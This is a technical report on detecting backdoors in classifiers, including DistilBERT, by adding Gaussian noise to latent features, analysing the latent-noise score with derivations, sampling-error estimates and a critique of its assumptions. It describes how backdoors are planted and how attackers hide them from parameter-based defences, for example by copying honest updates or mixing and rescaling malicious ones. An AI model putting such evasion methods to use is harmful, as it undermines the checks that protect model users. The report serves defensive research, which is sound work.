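# Testing Classifiers for Backdoors with Gaussian Noise in Latent Features

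## Backdoors, latent features and randomized smoothing

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, that output is usually one class, called the target class.

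A model from an unfamiliar source may have a backdoor. One recent proposal for detecting one is to add random noise to the model's internal activations and measure how much its predictions change. Pan and Tang (2026) defined a score of this kind, the latent-noise score, in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*. The score draws on two lines of research that developed separately, one on backdoors and the other on randomized smoothing, a technique that came out of work on a different attack.

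### How a backdoor works

The standard example of a backdoor is a sticker on a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied some training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on both the original and altered images. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

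The same network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean photographs, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. A second version, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, scored 90.2%. A buyer who tests the network on held-out photographs measures only this clean accuracy. None of those photographs shows a yellow square, so the test never activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues assume that the buyer rejects any model below a set accuracy, so the attacker must keep clean accuracy above that threshold.

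The attack success rate would expose the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the model assigns an input to the target class once someone has added the trigger. The 90.3% above is an attack success rate. The defender can't compute this rate without the trigger, which they don't have.

The defender also can't assume much about what the trigger looks like or how the attacker planted the backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues list visible patches, faint patterns blended over the whole image, natural objects such as glasses, and slight geometric warps. Some attacks generate a different trigger for every image. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoored models, points out that besides poisoning the training data, an attacker can alter the training algorithm or tune the model's parameters directly.

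Some backdoor defences test whether a model has a backdoor, and others test whether an input carries a trigger. *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists these as separate families, and they differ in what the defender has to work with. A defender screening inputs to a deployed model has the suspicious image, which contains the trigger if there is one. A defender vetting a model has to reach a verdict before any trigger has been found, using the parameters and perhaps a few clean inputs. The latent-noise score tests models for backdoors.

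IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a multi-year programme on this question called TrojAI. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that they concentrated on finished models because many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data. The programme produced two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large architectures. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, which takes far more computation, and was arguably the more successful method. A latent-noise test differs from both because it runs the model but does not try to find the trigger. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody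 can yet remove a known trojan and be certain that the model is clean afterwards. Rejecting a model is therefore safer than repairing it, which makes reliable detection more valuable.

### From an input to a prediction

A neural network classifier computes its answer in stages. For example, the network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits receives an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Several layers turn these into 512 other numbers, called the latent features and usually written z. A last layer turns z into ten scores, one per digit. The layers that produce z form the feature extractor, and the last layer is the head.

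Pan and Tang use the same split. In their notation an input x has latent features z = φ(x), and the head computes the scores

h = Vz + b,

where V is a matrix with one row per class and b is a list of constants. Each score, or logit, is therefore just a weighted sum of the latent features plus a constant.

There is some reason to look for backdoors at this depth. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer, a few steps before the head, that fired if and only if the trigger was present. Those neurons were inactive on clean inputs, which makes the backdoor hard to detect for anyone vetting a model.

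Logits can be any real numbers. To read them as probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(h_k) / Σ_j exp(h_j).

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. Adding 5 to both logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

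Suppose now that noise in the latent features moves the logits to 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, puts a single number on the size of that move. For an original distribution P and a new distribution Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i).

With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.881 × log(0.881/0.731) + 0.119 × log(0.119/0.269), or about 0.067. If the noise had instead reversed the logits to 0 and 2, so that the other class won with probability 0.881, the divergence would be 1.52. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q in the first example gives 0.083 instead of 0.067. Pan and Tang put the undisturbed prediction first.

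### Randomized smoothing

The idea of adding noise comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that make a network give a wrong answer. The attacker exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training, without tampering with the network. Many proposed defences worked only until someone devised a stronger attack, and researchers began to look for defences that could be proven to work.

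*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave one such method its present name and its sharpest guarantee. Others had proposed it shortly before, under the name PixelDP, with a looser guarantee. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies of x, runs f on all the copies, and returns the class that comes up most often. The noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same standard deviation σ in every pixel and no preferred direction.

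What makes g useful is that its answer provably cannot change near x. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it converts a probability into the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it. R is the certified radius, in ordinary Euclidean distance.

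Suppose σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the winning class gets 90% of the vote and the runner-up 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand pixels by about 5 steps each, without changing the winning class. A sticker can make a much larger change, since turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white in a greyscale image is a change of length 10.

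The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Shifting the image by a vector δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that give the winning class at least p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With that classifier, the winning class keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of length 0.5 cuts the share from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 cuts it to one half, where the vote could turn. No other classifier in this group can do worse, so the guarantee holds for all of them, regardless of architecture or training, even if they contain a backdoor. A certified radius describes only how stable the vote is around one image, so a backdoored network can have a large one.

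In practice p_A is not known exactly, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to estimate a lower bound on its probability. This left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet the procedure took 110 seconds per image, and their best classifier by this measure was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of images. They also had to train the underlying networks on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy ones.

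Pan and Tang's "randomized smoothing Kullback-Leibler divergence" is less closely related to randomized smoothing than its name suggests. They take the isotropic Gaussian noise from Cohen and colleagues, but add it to the latent features z rather than to the pixels, and they do not require the network to have been trained to handle it. Instead of taking a vote, they average the KL divergence between the undisturbed prediction and each disturbed one. In the two-class example, moving the logits from (2, 0) to (1, 0) does not change the predicted class, so a vote would not register the move, but the KL divergence is 0.067.

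The latent-noise score does not use a vote, so it loses the guarantee of randomized smoothing. The smoothing theorem relates the share of votes at one point to the outcome of the vote at nearby points, and it has no counterpart for an average divergence read as evidence of tampering. The score therefore has no certified radius and no proven error rate. A certified backdoor detector does exist, but it gets its guarantee by calibrating on clean reference models. Whether the latent-noise score picks out backdoored models is a question for argument and experiment.

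Smoothing can also be used against backdoors during training. The defender adds noise to the training data, trains many models on the noisy versions and lets them vote, which certifies that a limited amount of poisoning could not have changed the answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) took a first step in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. On a task with two handwritten digits, they could guarantee correct answers on 36% of test images if the attacker altered at most two pixels or labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) covers attackers who change only labels, and replaces the sampling with an exact calculation for linear classifiers. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained up to 1,000 networks per task and obtained a bound on the trigger's size with the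 same form as Cohen's radius. The most general version so far is *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), which also trains each model on a random subsample, so that most of the poisoned examples are left out. With 2% of the training set poisoned, this method still certified over 45% of images on a two-digit task where RAB's certificates had already failed at lower rates. These methods all require control of the training, so they cannot show whether a finished model from elsewhere has a backdoor. Weber and colleagues describe backdoor detection as an orthogonal line of research.

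### Decentralized federated learning

Pan and Tang proposed their score for decentralized federated learning, where participants constantly receive trained models from each other. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In the standard version, each trains on its own data and sends the resulting model to a central server, which averages the models. The decentralized version has no server, so each participant, or node, exchanges models with its neighbours in a network, averages what it receives with its own model, trains further, and repeats. A single malicious node can therefore pass a backdoored model to its neighbours, and the backdoor can then spread one hop per round.

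A node checking a neighbour's model has all of the model's parameters, so it can run the model on any input and add noise at any point in the computation. It does not have the neighbour's training data, which may be quite different from its own. Two models can therefore behave differently even if neither has a backdoor.

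## The latent-noise score and what it measures

In Pan and Tang's method, a node computes three numbers when it audits a neighbour's model. The first measures how concentrated the model's predictions are when the inputs are synthetic nonsense. The second measures how far a few neurons stand out from the rest on ordinary inputs. The third is the latent-noise score, ρ_RS.

### Computing the score

The node starts with a single input x, the anchor input, and runs the model on it once. This gives the latent features z and the undisturbed class probabilities, P_clean. The node then does the following:

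1. Draw B independent vectors ε of isotropic Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. Add each noise vector to z and run the head on the sum, which gives B disturbed predictions, P_noisy.
3. Compute the KL divergence from P_clean to each P_noisy.
4. Average the B divergences, multiply the average by a constant κ, and take the exponential of minus the result.

As a formula,

ρ_RS = exp(−(κ/B) × Σ_m D(P_clean ‖ P_noisy^(m))).

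Suppose B = 4 and the four divergences are 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. Their average is 0.03, and with κ = 5 the score is exp(−0.15), or 0.86. An average of 0.4 would give exp(−2), or 0.14. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the score cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if none of the noise changes the prediction.

The constant κ determines which differences in average divergence show clearly in the score. At κ = 5, the score falls to one half when the average divergence is 0.139, and every average above 1 gives a score below 0.007, so two badly disturbed models get almost the same score. Changing κ never changes the ranking of two models, because a larger average always gives a smaller score, but it changes the gaps between scores. Those gaps matter when a node compares a neighbour's score with the median of its peers.

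Pan and Tang call ρ_RS an anomaly score, but on their account low values are suspicious, rather than high ones. They expect noise to disturb a backdoored model's predictions more than a clean model's.

### The two published settings

Pan and Tang used the score in two experiments, with different settings in each.

| | Text test | Image test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort sentences from medical abstracts into 5 categories | Sort traffic signs into 43 classes |
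| Network | DistilBERT, a Transformer with 67 million parameters | Small convolutional network with 0.27 million parameters |
| Where the noise enters | Embedding layer, 64 tokens | A fully connected layer |
| Noise level σ | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Noise draws B | 8 | 16 |
| κ | 5 | Not stated |
| Anchor input | One fixed English sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps..." | A clean input, for example a tensor of Gaussian random numbers |

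The embedding layer is the first layer of a Transformer. It turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which has 768 coordinates in DistilBERT. With 64 tokens, the "latent features" are therefore 49,152 numbers. The network has hardly begun to process them when the noise is added, since all six of DistilBERT's Transformer layers still have to run, so the text test is close to a test with noise in the input. Gaussian noise can't be added to the words themselves because words are discrete, and the embedding layer is the first place where it makes sense.

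In the image test, the noise enters near the output. The network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, the second of which is the head. If the noise is added to the head's input features, only one matrix multiplication and a softmax follow.

The text and image tests use the same formula but measure different things. The text test measures how almost all of the network responds to corrupted word vectors, while the image test measures how the last layer responds to corrupted features. A score of 0.9 on one test has no particular relation to a score of 0.9 on the other. The noise levels can't be compared directly either, because word vectors and deep features have different numerical scales.

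Neither suggested anchor is an ordinary example of the task. The sentence about the fox does not come from a medical abstract, and a Gaussian tensor does not look like a traffic sign. A node can make such anchors without any data, but training does not determine how confident a model should be on them, and that confidence has a large effect on the score.

### What a linear head does with the noise

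Pan and Tang do not derive the average divergence for a linear head. The derivation below and the numerical examples based on it are original to this report, though the derivation uses only standard steps.

Let v_k be the row of V for class k, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives class k on the anchor without noise. Adding ε to the features adds v_k·ε to the logit of class k. After the softmax, the new probability of class k is

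q_k = p_k exp(v_k·ε) / Σ_j p_j exp(v_j·ε).

Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

D = log Σ_j p_j exp(v_j·ε) − Σ_k p_k (v_k·ε).

The last sum is v̄·ε, where v̄ = Σ_k p_k v_k is the average of the rows, weighted by the probabilities on the anchor. Moving it inside the logarithm gives

D = log Σ_k p_k exp((v_k − v̄)·ε).

This is exact for noise of any size.

For small noise it simplifies further. Expand each exponential to second order, as 1 + a + a²/2. The first-order terms cancel, because the weighted average of v_k − v̄ is zero, and what remains is

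D ≈ ½ Σ_k p_k ((v_k − v̄)·ε)².

With isotropic noise, the average of (a·ε)² over many draws is σ²‖a‖² for any fixed vector a. So the average divergence is approximately

(σ²/2) Σ_k p_k ‖v_k − v̄‖².

Related formulas appear in work on language models. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the same second-order expansion for a small change in the logits. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studies Gaussian noise as protection for stored activations and gets an expected divergence of half the trace of FΣ. Σ is the noise covariance, and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small step in each direction. For isotropic noise and a linear head, Bell's expression reduces to the one above.

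The sum in the approximation is a variance that measures how far apart the rows of V are, weighting each class by its probability on the anchor. It equals Σ p_j p_k ‖v_j − v_k‖² over all pairs of classes, so a pair contributes appreciably only if both classes have some probability on the anchor or their rows are very far apart.

The formula uses only the probabilities on one input and the weights of one layer, and has no term for a trigger or a target class. Suppose two models have the same head and the same features on the anchor, but one has a backdoor in its feature extractor. With the same noise draws, they get exactly the same score, no matter how differently they respond to an image containing the trigger. A backdoor can affect the score only if it changes the head or the model's response to the anchor.

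If the classifier has a linear head, a defender could also compute the approximation without simulating noise, using the p_k from one forward pass and the v_k from the parameters. Simulation includes the higher-order terms, which matter when the noise is large, but it adds sampling error.

Pan and Tang describe the score as evaluating local Lipschitz continuity, meaning that small changes in the features can cause only proportionately small changes in the output. But a Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the worst direction, while the score averages over random directions. With 43 classes, at most 42 independent directions affect the prediction. In a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, noise along all the others leaves the probabilities unchanged.

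### Confidence on the anchor

The role of confidence is easiest to see with two classes. Let w be the difference between the two rows of V and p the probability of the leading class. The approximation becomes

(σ²/2) × p(1 − p) × ‖w‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, where the model is least confident, and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The table shows how this factor affects the score at σ = 0.5 and κ = 5. The averages come from numerically integrating the exact formula over the noise.

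| Probability of the leading class | Average KL, ‖w‖ = 1 | Score | Average KL, ‖w‖ = 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.0013 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

In the columns for ‖w‖ = 1, the score rises from 0.86 to 0.99 even though the head does not change. The models differ only in their confidence on the anchor.

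Statisticians studied this quantity long before anyone used it to look for backdoors. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) studied classifiers trained on features with artificial noise added. For logistic regression, the two-class version of a linear head with a softmax, they showed that the noise acts as an extra penalty on the model. With Gaussian noise, that penalty is exactly the average KL divergence above, summed over the training examples. Their small-noise approximation is the same product of σ²/2, the squared length of the weights and p(1 − p). They point out that a model can lower the penalty through smaller weights or more confident predictions.

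Wager and colleagues also note that the penalty does not depend on the labels. The latent-noise score doesn't either, so a model that confidently misclassifies the anchor scores as well as one that confidently classifies it correctly. The score can therefore be used when the anchor is a tensor of random numbers, which has no correct label.

They found the small-noise formula generally very accurate, though it tends to be too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. The first two columns of the table fit this pattern. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.0313, compared with an exact average of 0.0303, and at p = 0.99 it gives 0.00124, compared with 0.00131.

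The formula is inaccurate in the columns for ‖w‖ = 10. It requires σ‖w‖, the standard deviation that the noise produces in the gap between the two logits, to be small, and here it is 5. At p = 0.99 the formula gives an average divergence of 0.12 and a score of 0.54, but the true values are 0.56 and 0.06. The logit gap at this p is 4.6, so the noise reverses the prediction in about 18% of draws, and those draws account for most of the average. Moving the gap towards the other class by 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives divergences of 0.007, 0.14, 0.86 and 2.4, while moving it by 5 in the opposite direction gives only 0.04.

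A backdoor could lower the score by enlarging the target class's weights. Suppose the model gives the target class a probability of 0.001 on the anchor and nearly all the rest to one other class. If planting the backdoor increases the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows from 1 to 10, while leaving the anchor's probabilities unchanged, the score falls from 0.999 to 0.30. But the same fall would occur in a clean model whose weights were that large for another reason, such as the scale of its features. Whether backdoors actually enlarge the target class's weights is an empirical question.

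The score also depends on the number of classes. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 43 classes whose rows are all at distance 1 from each other, the small-noise formula gives a score of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for a two-class model with evenly split probability. This isn't a problem among nodes that train on the same list of classes, as Pan and Tang's do, but it means that no single threshold works for all models.

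The anchor is a more serious problem. Training on traffic signs does little to constrain a network's prediction for a Gaussian tensor, so that prediction is largely a matter of chance. One clean model might give 99% to a single class, while another might divide its probability among several. If their heads are similar, the second would get a lower score. Some variation of this kind is likely because the nodes have different training data. Averaging over several anchors would remove some of it, but would not help with a model that is less confident than its peers on every anchor, for example because its node has less data.

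### Noise at the embedding layer

The linear-head formula does not apply directly to the text test, because the noise passes through six Transformer layers before it reaches the output. But a smooth network is almost linear over short distances, so for small enough noise the change in the logits is approximately Jε, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the embeddings. The formula for the average then holds approximately, with the rows of J replacing the rows of V. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* uses the same linear approximation to calculate the divergence caused by a small intervention at a hidden layer.

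Unlike V, J depends on the anchor and on every layer above the noise. So in principle the text test can respond to a backdoor anywhere in those layers, if it changes how the network behaves around the anchor sentence. The test will also respond to any other difference between two models in those layers.

The approximation holds only while the network stays nearly linear over the distance the noise covers. At σ = 0.12, the noise vector has a typical length of 3.3 per token and about 27 across all 64 tokens. Pan and Tang do not report how the divergence changes as σ varies, so it is hard to know whether this noise is small enough for the approximation to hold.

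Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give some evidence on the general question in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They ran language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They then replaced the last token's activations after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, and shifted the mixture from one prompt to the other in 50 steps. With dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then hardly changed again, whereas it would have changed steadily if the later layers were linear. With similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", the change was close to steady.

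Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They found none in models with random weights, and found that the boundaries grow sharper with more training and in larger models. In one model they repeated the test after the seventh layer, where the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

If DistilBERT behaves in the same way, a text score mostly measures whether the noise carries the anchor over a boundary. If a model's anchor is well inside a stable region, its score would be close to 1 at low noise and then fall rapidly once σ is large enough for the noise to reach the edge, instead of following the approximation's smooth σ² curve. Two clean models could also score differently because one has had more training. However, unlike Pan and Tang's experiment, this one used models that predict the next word, changed one token's activations instead of 64, and moved towards another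 real activation instead of in a random direction.

Part of any such jump can come from the KL divergence itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a step-like curve even when activations change linearly at the model's last layer, just before the unembedding (the linear map from activations to word scores). The two-class example above has an exactly linear head, and its curve has the same shape, with divergences of 0.007, 0.14, 0.86 and 2.4 at equal intervals. Janiak and colleagues measured the distance between final-layer activations instead of a KL divergence, so their jumps must come from the network. In the text test both effects are possible, and the score alone cannot separate them.

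### Sampling error

With only 8 or 16 noise draws, the average divergence is a rough estimate. For two classes and small noise, the size of the error follows directly from the derivation. Each draw gives a divergence proportional to (w·ε)², the square of a normal variable. Such a square has a standard deviation √2 times its mean, so the average of B draws has a relative standard error of

√(2/B).

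The relative standard error of the estimated average divergence is 50% at B = 8 draws and 35% at B = 16. If the true average is 0.03, an estimate from eight draws will often be as low as 0.015 or as high as 0.045, which corresponds to scores from 0.93 down to 0.80. An error of that size is comparable to the difference between a model that is undecided about the anchor and one that is 90% confident. The distribution is also skewed, with about 68% of single draws falling below the mean and a few large ones offsetting them.

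More classes reduce the score's relative error, because the divergence then sums contributions from several directions, which partly average out within a single draw. Hallman (2024), in *Extremal bounds for Gaussian trace estimation*, studies estimating the trace of a matrix A by averaging εᵀAε over B random Gaussian vectors, which is what the latent-noise score does when the noise is small. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is 2/B times the sum of the squared entries of A. Its relative standard error is at most √(2/B) divided by the square root of the effective rank of A. The effective rank is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, and is roughly the number of directions that share the sensitivity.

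For a given number of classes and draws, the error is lowest when the classes are equally likely and their rows are equally spaced. With five such classes, the effective rank is 4, and eight draws give an error of 25%. With 43 such classes and 16 draws, the error is about 5%. If the model is instead nearly certain of one class and divides the rest evenly among the other 42, the error at 16 draws is about 18%, because noise that lowers the leading logit raises the probabilities of all 42 other classes together. If almost all of the remaining probability belongs to one other class, the effective rank is close to 1 and the error returns to 35%.

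Larger noise can make the score less reliable. In the example with p = 0.999 and ‖w‖ = 10, the true average corresponds to a score of 0.30, but only about 8% of draws reverse the prediction. Roughly half of runs with eight draws contain no reversal and give scores far above 0.30, so the same model could pass the test in one run and fail it in another.

More draws reduce the error, and bringing the two-class error down to 5% takes 800. Hallman also quotes a bound from Cortinovis and Kressner, which guarantees that about 1,600 draws give an estimate within 10% of the truth in at least 95% of runs, even at an effective rank of 1. When the noise enters just before the head, 1,600 draws take almost no compute because each one only runs a small linear layer. In the text test, each draw requires a pass through nearly the whole Transformer, which takes much more compute.

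Another option, which takes less computation, is to use the same noise vectors for every model. Much of the sampling error then affects all the scores alike, so it cancels when a node compares its neighbours by the differences between their scores. If the draws happen to be large in a direction to which one model is sensitive, they are also large for every other model sensitive to that direction. Simulation specialists call this method common random numbers.

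Using the same noise draws for two models reduces the error in comparing them more when their heads are similar. In the two-class case with small noise, the correlation between the models' divergences on shared draws is the squared cosine of the angle between their weight differences w. Suppose that cosine is 0.9 and both models have a true average divergence of 0.03. With eight separate draws for each model, the difference between their estimated averages has a standard error of 0.021. With eight shared draws, the correlation is 0.81 and the standard error falls to 0.009. Matching that precision with separate draws would take more than five times as many.

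Pan and Tang's definition does not specify whether a node reuses its draws. A node that does should keep them private, because an attacker who knew them could tune a model to those vectors. Pairing each draw ε with its opposite, −ε, is another standard way to reduce sampling error, but it barely helps here because the small-noise divergence is the same for both.

Shared draws work best in settings like decentralized federated learning, where nodes repeatedly average their models, so a given coordinate of z represents much the same thing in each. When networks are trained separately from different random starting points, coordinate 17 in one may have nothing to do with coordinate 17 in another. The two networks' weight differences will be close to perpendicular, so sharing the noise will make almost no difference.

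## The argument that a hidden backdoor makes predictions fragile

The formula for the latent-noise score has no term for a trigger, so a low score is evidence of a backdoor only if planting one makes predictions less stable around the anchor. Pan and Tang argue that it does, at least when the attacker is trying to avoid detection. Their argument has five premises:

1. The defender also runs each model on private random inputs and treats confident answers as suspicious.
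2. An attacker who cannot see those inputs must make the model uncertain on random inputs in general.
3. The model must still be confident on inputs that contain the trigger.
4. A model can meet both demands only by having a sharp boundary just outside the clean data.
5. Clean models are smooth there.

If all five hold, a little noise in the latent features should change a backdoored model's predictions more than a clean model's.

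### Confidence on random inputs

Pan and Tang expect a clean model to divide its probability almost evenly among the classes when its input is random noise. The features of such an input should point in no particular direction and so favour no class. In a backdoored model, the weights that respond to the trigger have to be large enough to override everything else in the image. An input that only slightly resembles the trigger may therefore produce a confident prediction.

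The argument about clean models assumes that the features average zero. But in the paper's model definition, the features are outputs of an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their average is positive unless every feature is inactive. A clean model could therefore favour the same class on most random inputs. This problem is less serious than it might be, because the defender compares models with each other and does not require any of them to be perfectly uncertain.

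A bigger limitation is that the argument only covers attackers who expect the random inputs and train against them. Neither attacker in Pan and Tang's experiments did this, so the experiments do not test the argument. In the text test, the attacker copied honest updates for the main body of the network, which holds over 80% of the parameters, and put the backdoor in the embedding and output layers. In the image test, the attacker mixed 60% of a malicious update with 40% of an honest one and rescaled the result. Both methods hide a backdoor from defences that compare parameters, but neither makes the model less confident on noise.

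Pan and Tang could reply that the two tests are meant to work together. A careless attacker's model fails the test with random inputs, while a careful attacker can pass that test but is left with a fragile model. Using both tests is sensible, but this argument gives no reason to expect a low latent-noise score from an ordinary backdoor, such as the yellow square on the stop sign.

### The position of the sharp boundary

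By Pan and Tang's own account, a clean model is confident on real data and uncertain on noise, so its confidence must also fall somewhere between the two. A backdoor adds a second region of confidence around the triggered inputs. How steeply confidence has to fall outside that region depends on how far the random inputs are from it.

In the image test, the random inputs are much farther from ordinary images than the triggered images are. In one of the random inputs, each of the 3,072 values is either 3 or −3, while the trigger sets a patch of 4 by 4 pixels to 4. If ordinary pixel values have mean 0 and variance 1, as seems likely from these numbers, the trigger moves an image by a distance of about 29, and the random input is about 175 away from the original image. A model could be fully confident on the triggered image and gradually become uncertain between there and the random input.

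An attacker who doesn't know which random inputs the defender uses might also penalize confidence on milder noise, close to real images, which would force a steeper change. However, a clean model often stays confident on a lightly corrupted image, so an attacker who wants to imitate one has little reason to do this. Some backdoors don't need a steep region. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs one in a network that is smooth after its first layer, although its secret change to the input leaves the output almost the same instead of producing a target class.

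Even if a sharp boundary exists, the test may not reach it. Pan and Tang conclude that a small perturbation of the "malicious latent representation" disrupts the prediction. That representation belongs to an input with the trigger, while the test perturbs an anchor without the trigger.

### A two-dimensional example

In a small example constructed for this report, the latent features have two coordinates, and the clean examples of class A cluster around (0, 0). The model gives class A a probability of 0.99 everywhere except in a narrow rectangle, where it gives the target class 0.99. The rectangle runs from 1 to 2 on the first axis and from -0.1 to 0.1 on the second. The trigger moves an input's features into this rectangle.

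Because the edges of the rectangle are perfectly sharp, a noise draw that crosses an edge gives a KL divergence of 4.50, and any other draw gives zero. The average divergence is therefore 4.50 times the share of draws that cross. The table shows the resulting scores at κ = 5.

| Anchor | Noise level σ | Draws that change the prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), centre of the cluster | 0.25 | 0.001% | 1.00 |
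| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.36% | 0.92 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1.1% | 0.78 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| (−1, 0), far side of the cluster | 0.5 | 0.0005% | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0), close to the rectangle | 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.30 |
| (1.5, 0), inside the rectangle | 0.5 | 89% | 0.00 |

In the last row, which is the case that Pan and Tang describe, they are right that noise almost always pushes the features out of the rectangle. But a defender needs the trigger to get an anchor inside the rectangle. From the centre of the cluster, the same model scores 0.92 at σ = 0.5 if the average is computed exactly. With 16 draws, about 94% of audits would never hit the rectangle and would score exactly 1. More noise helps only up to a point, because at σ = 2 most draws overshoot the rectangle or pass to one side of it.

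A clean model can easily do worse. If an ordinary neighbouring class replaces the rectangle and begins just as abruptly at a distance of 0.8 from the anchor, noise at σ = 0.5 crosses that boundary in 5.5% of draws and the score is 0.29. The test measures how close the anchor is to a boundary and how much space lies beyond it, but it can't show whether an attacker put the boundary there.

The example needs nonlinear layers after the noise. If the noise is added just before a linear head, as it may be in the image test, the boundary between any two classes is a straight line (or a flat surface in more dimensions), so class A's region can't contain a small pocket of another class. This helps the defender, because noise can't go around a straight line. If the line is at a distance of 1, noise at σ = 0.5 crosses it in 2.3% of draws, and the score is 0.60 instead of 0.92. But an honest class whose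 line is at the same distance has the same effect on the score.

The target region may also be wider than the example suggests. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor as a region of feature space that many patterns can reach, rather than a response to one trigger. They applied defences that reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, then found other patterns that still worked more than 90% of the time. If the rectangle were 2 wide instead of 0.2, the score from the centre of the cluster would fall from 0.92 to 0.61. However, Abad and colleagues found their patterns by optimizing towards the target class, so their results show that a search can reach the region, but not that random noise will.

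Another response is to feed random vectors directly into the head without an anchor, as *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) does. This tests the whole feature space instead of one neighbourhood.

### Whether backdoors bring the boundary closer

The best evidence for the fragility argument comes from ordinary backdoors, which Pan and Tang's reasoning does not cover. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) computed, for each class, the shortest single shift that, added to the features of every clean example just before a linear head, moves all the examples into that class. They expected this shift to be unusually short for the target class, because training on triggered examples pulls that class's boundary towards the clean data.

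They then expressed each class's shift length as a number of standard deviations from the average over all classes in the same network. They did this on three image datasets, using one clean network and six networks backdoored by different attacks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Shortest shift, clean network | Shortest shift, backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 |
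| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 |

The target class had the shortest shift in all 18 backdoored networks. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger than they look, because this number cannot fall below −3 with ten classes.

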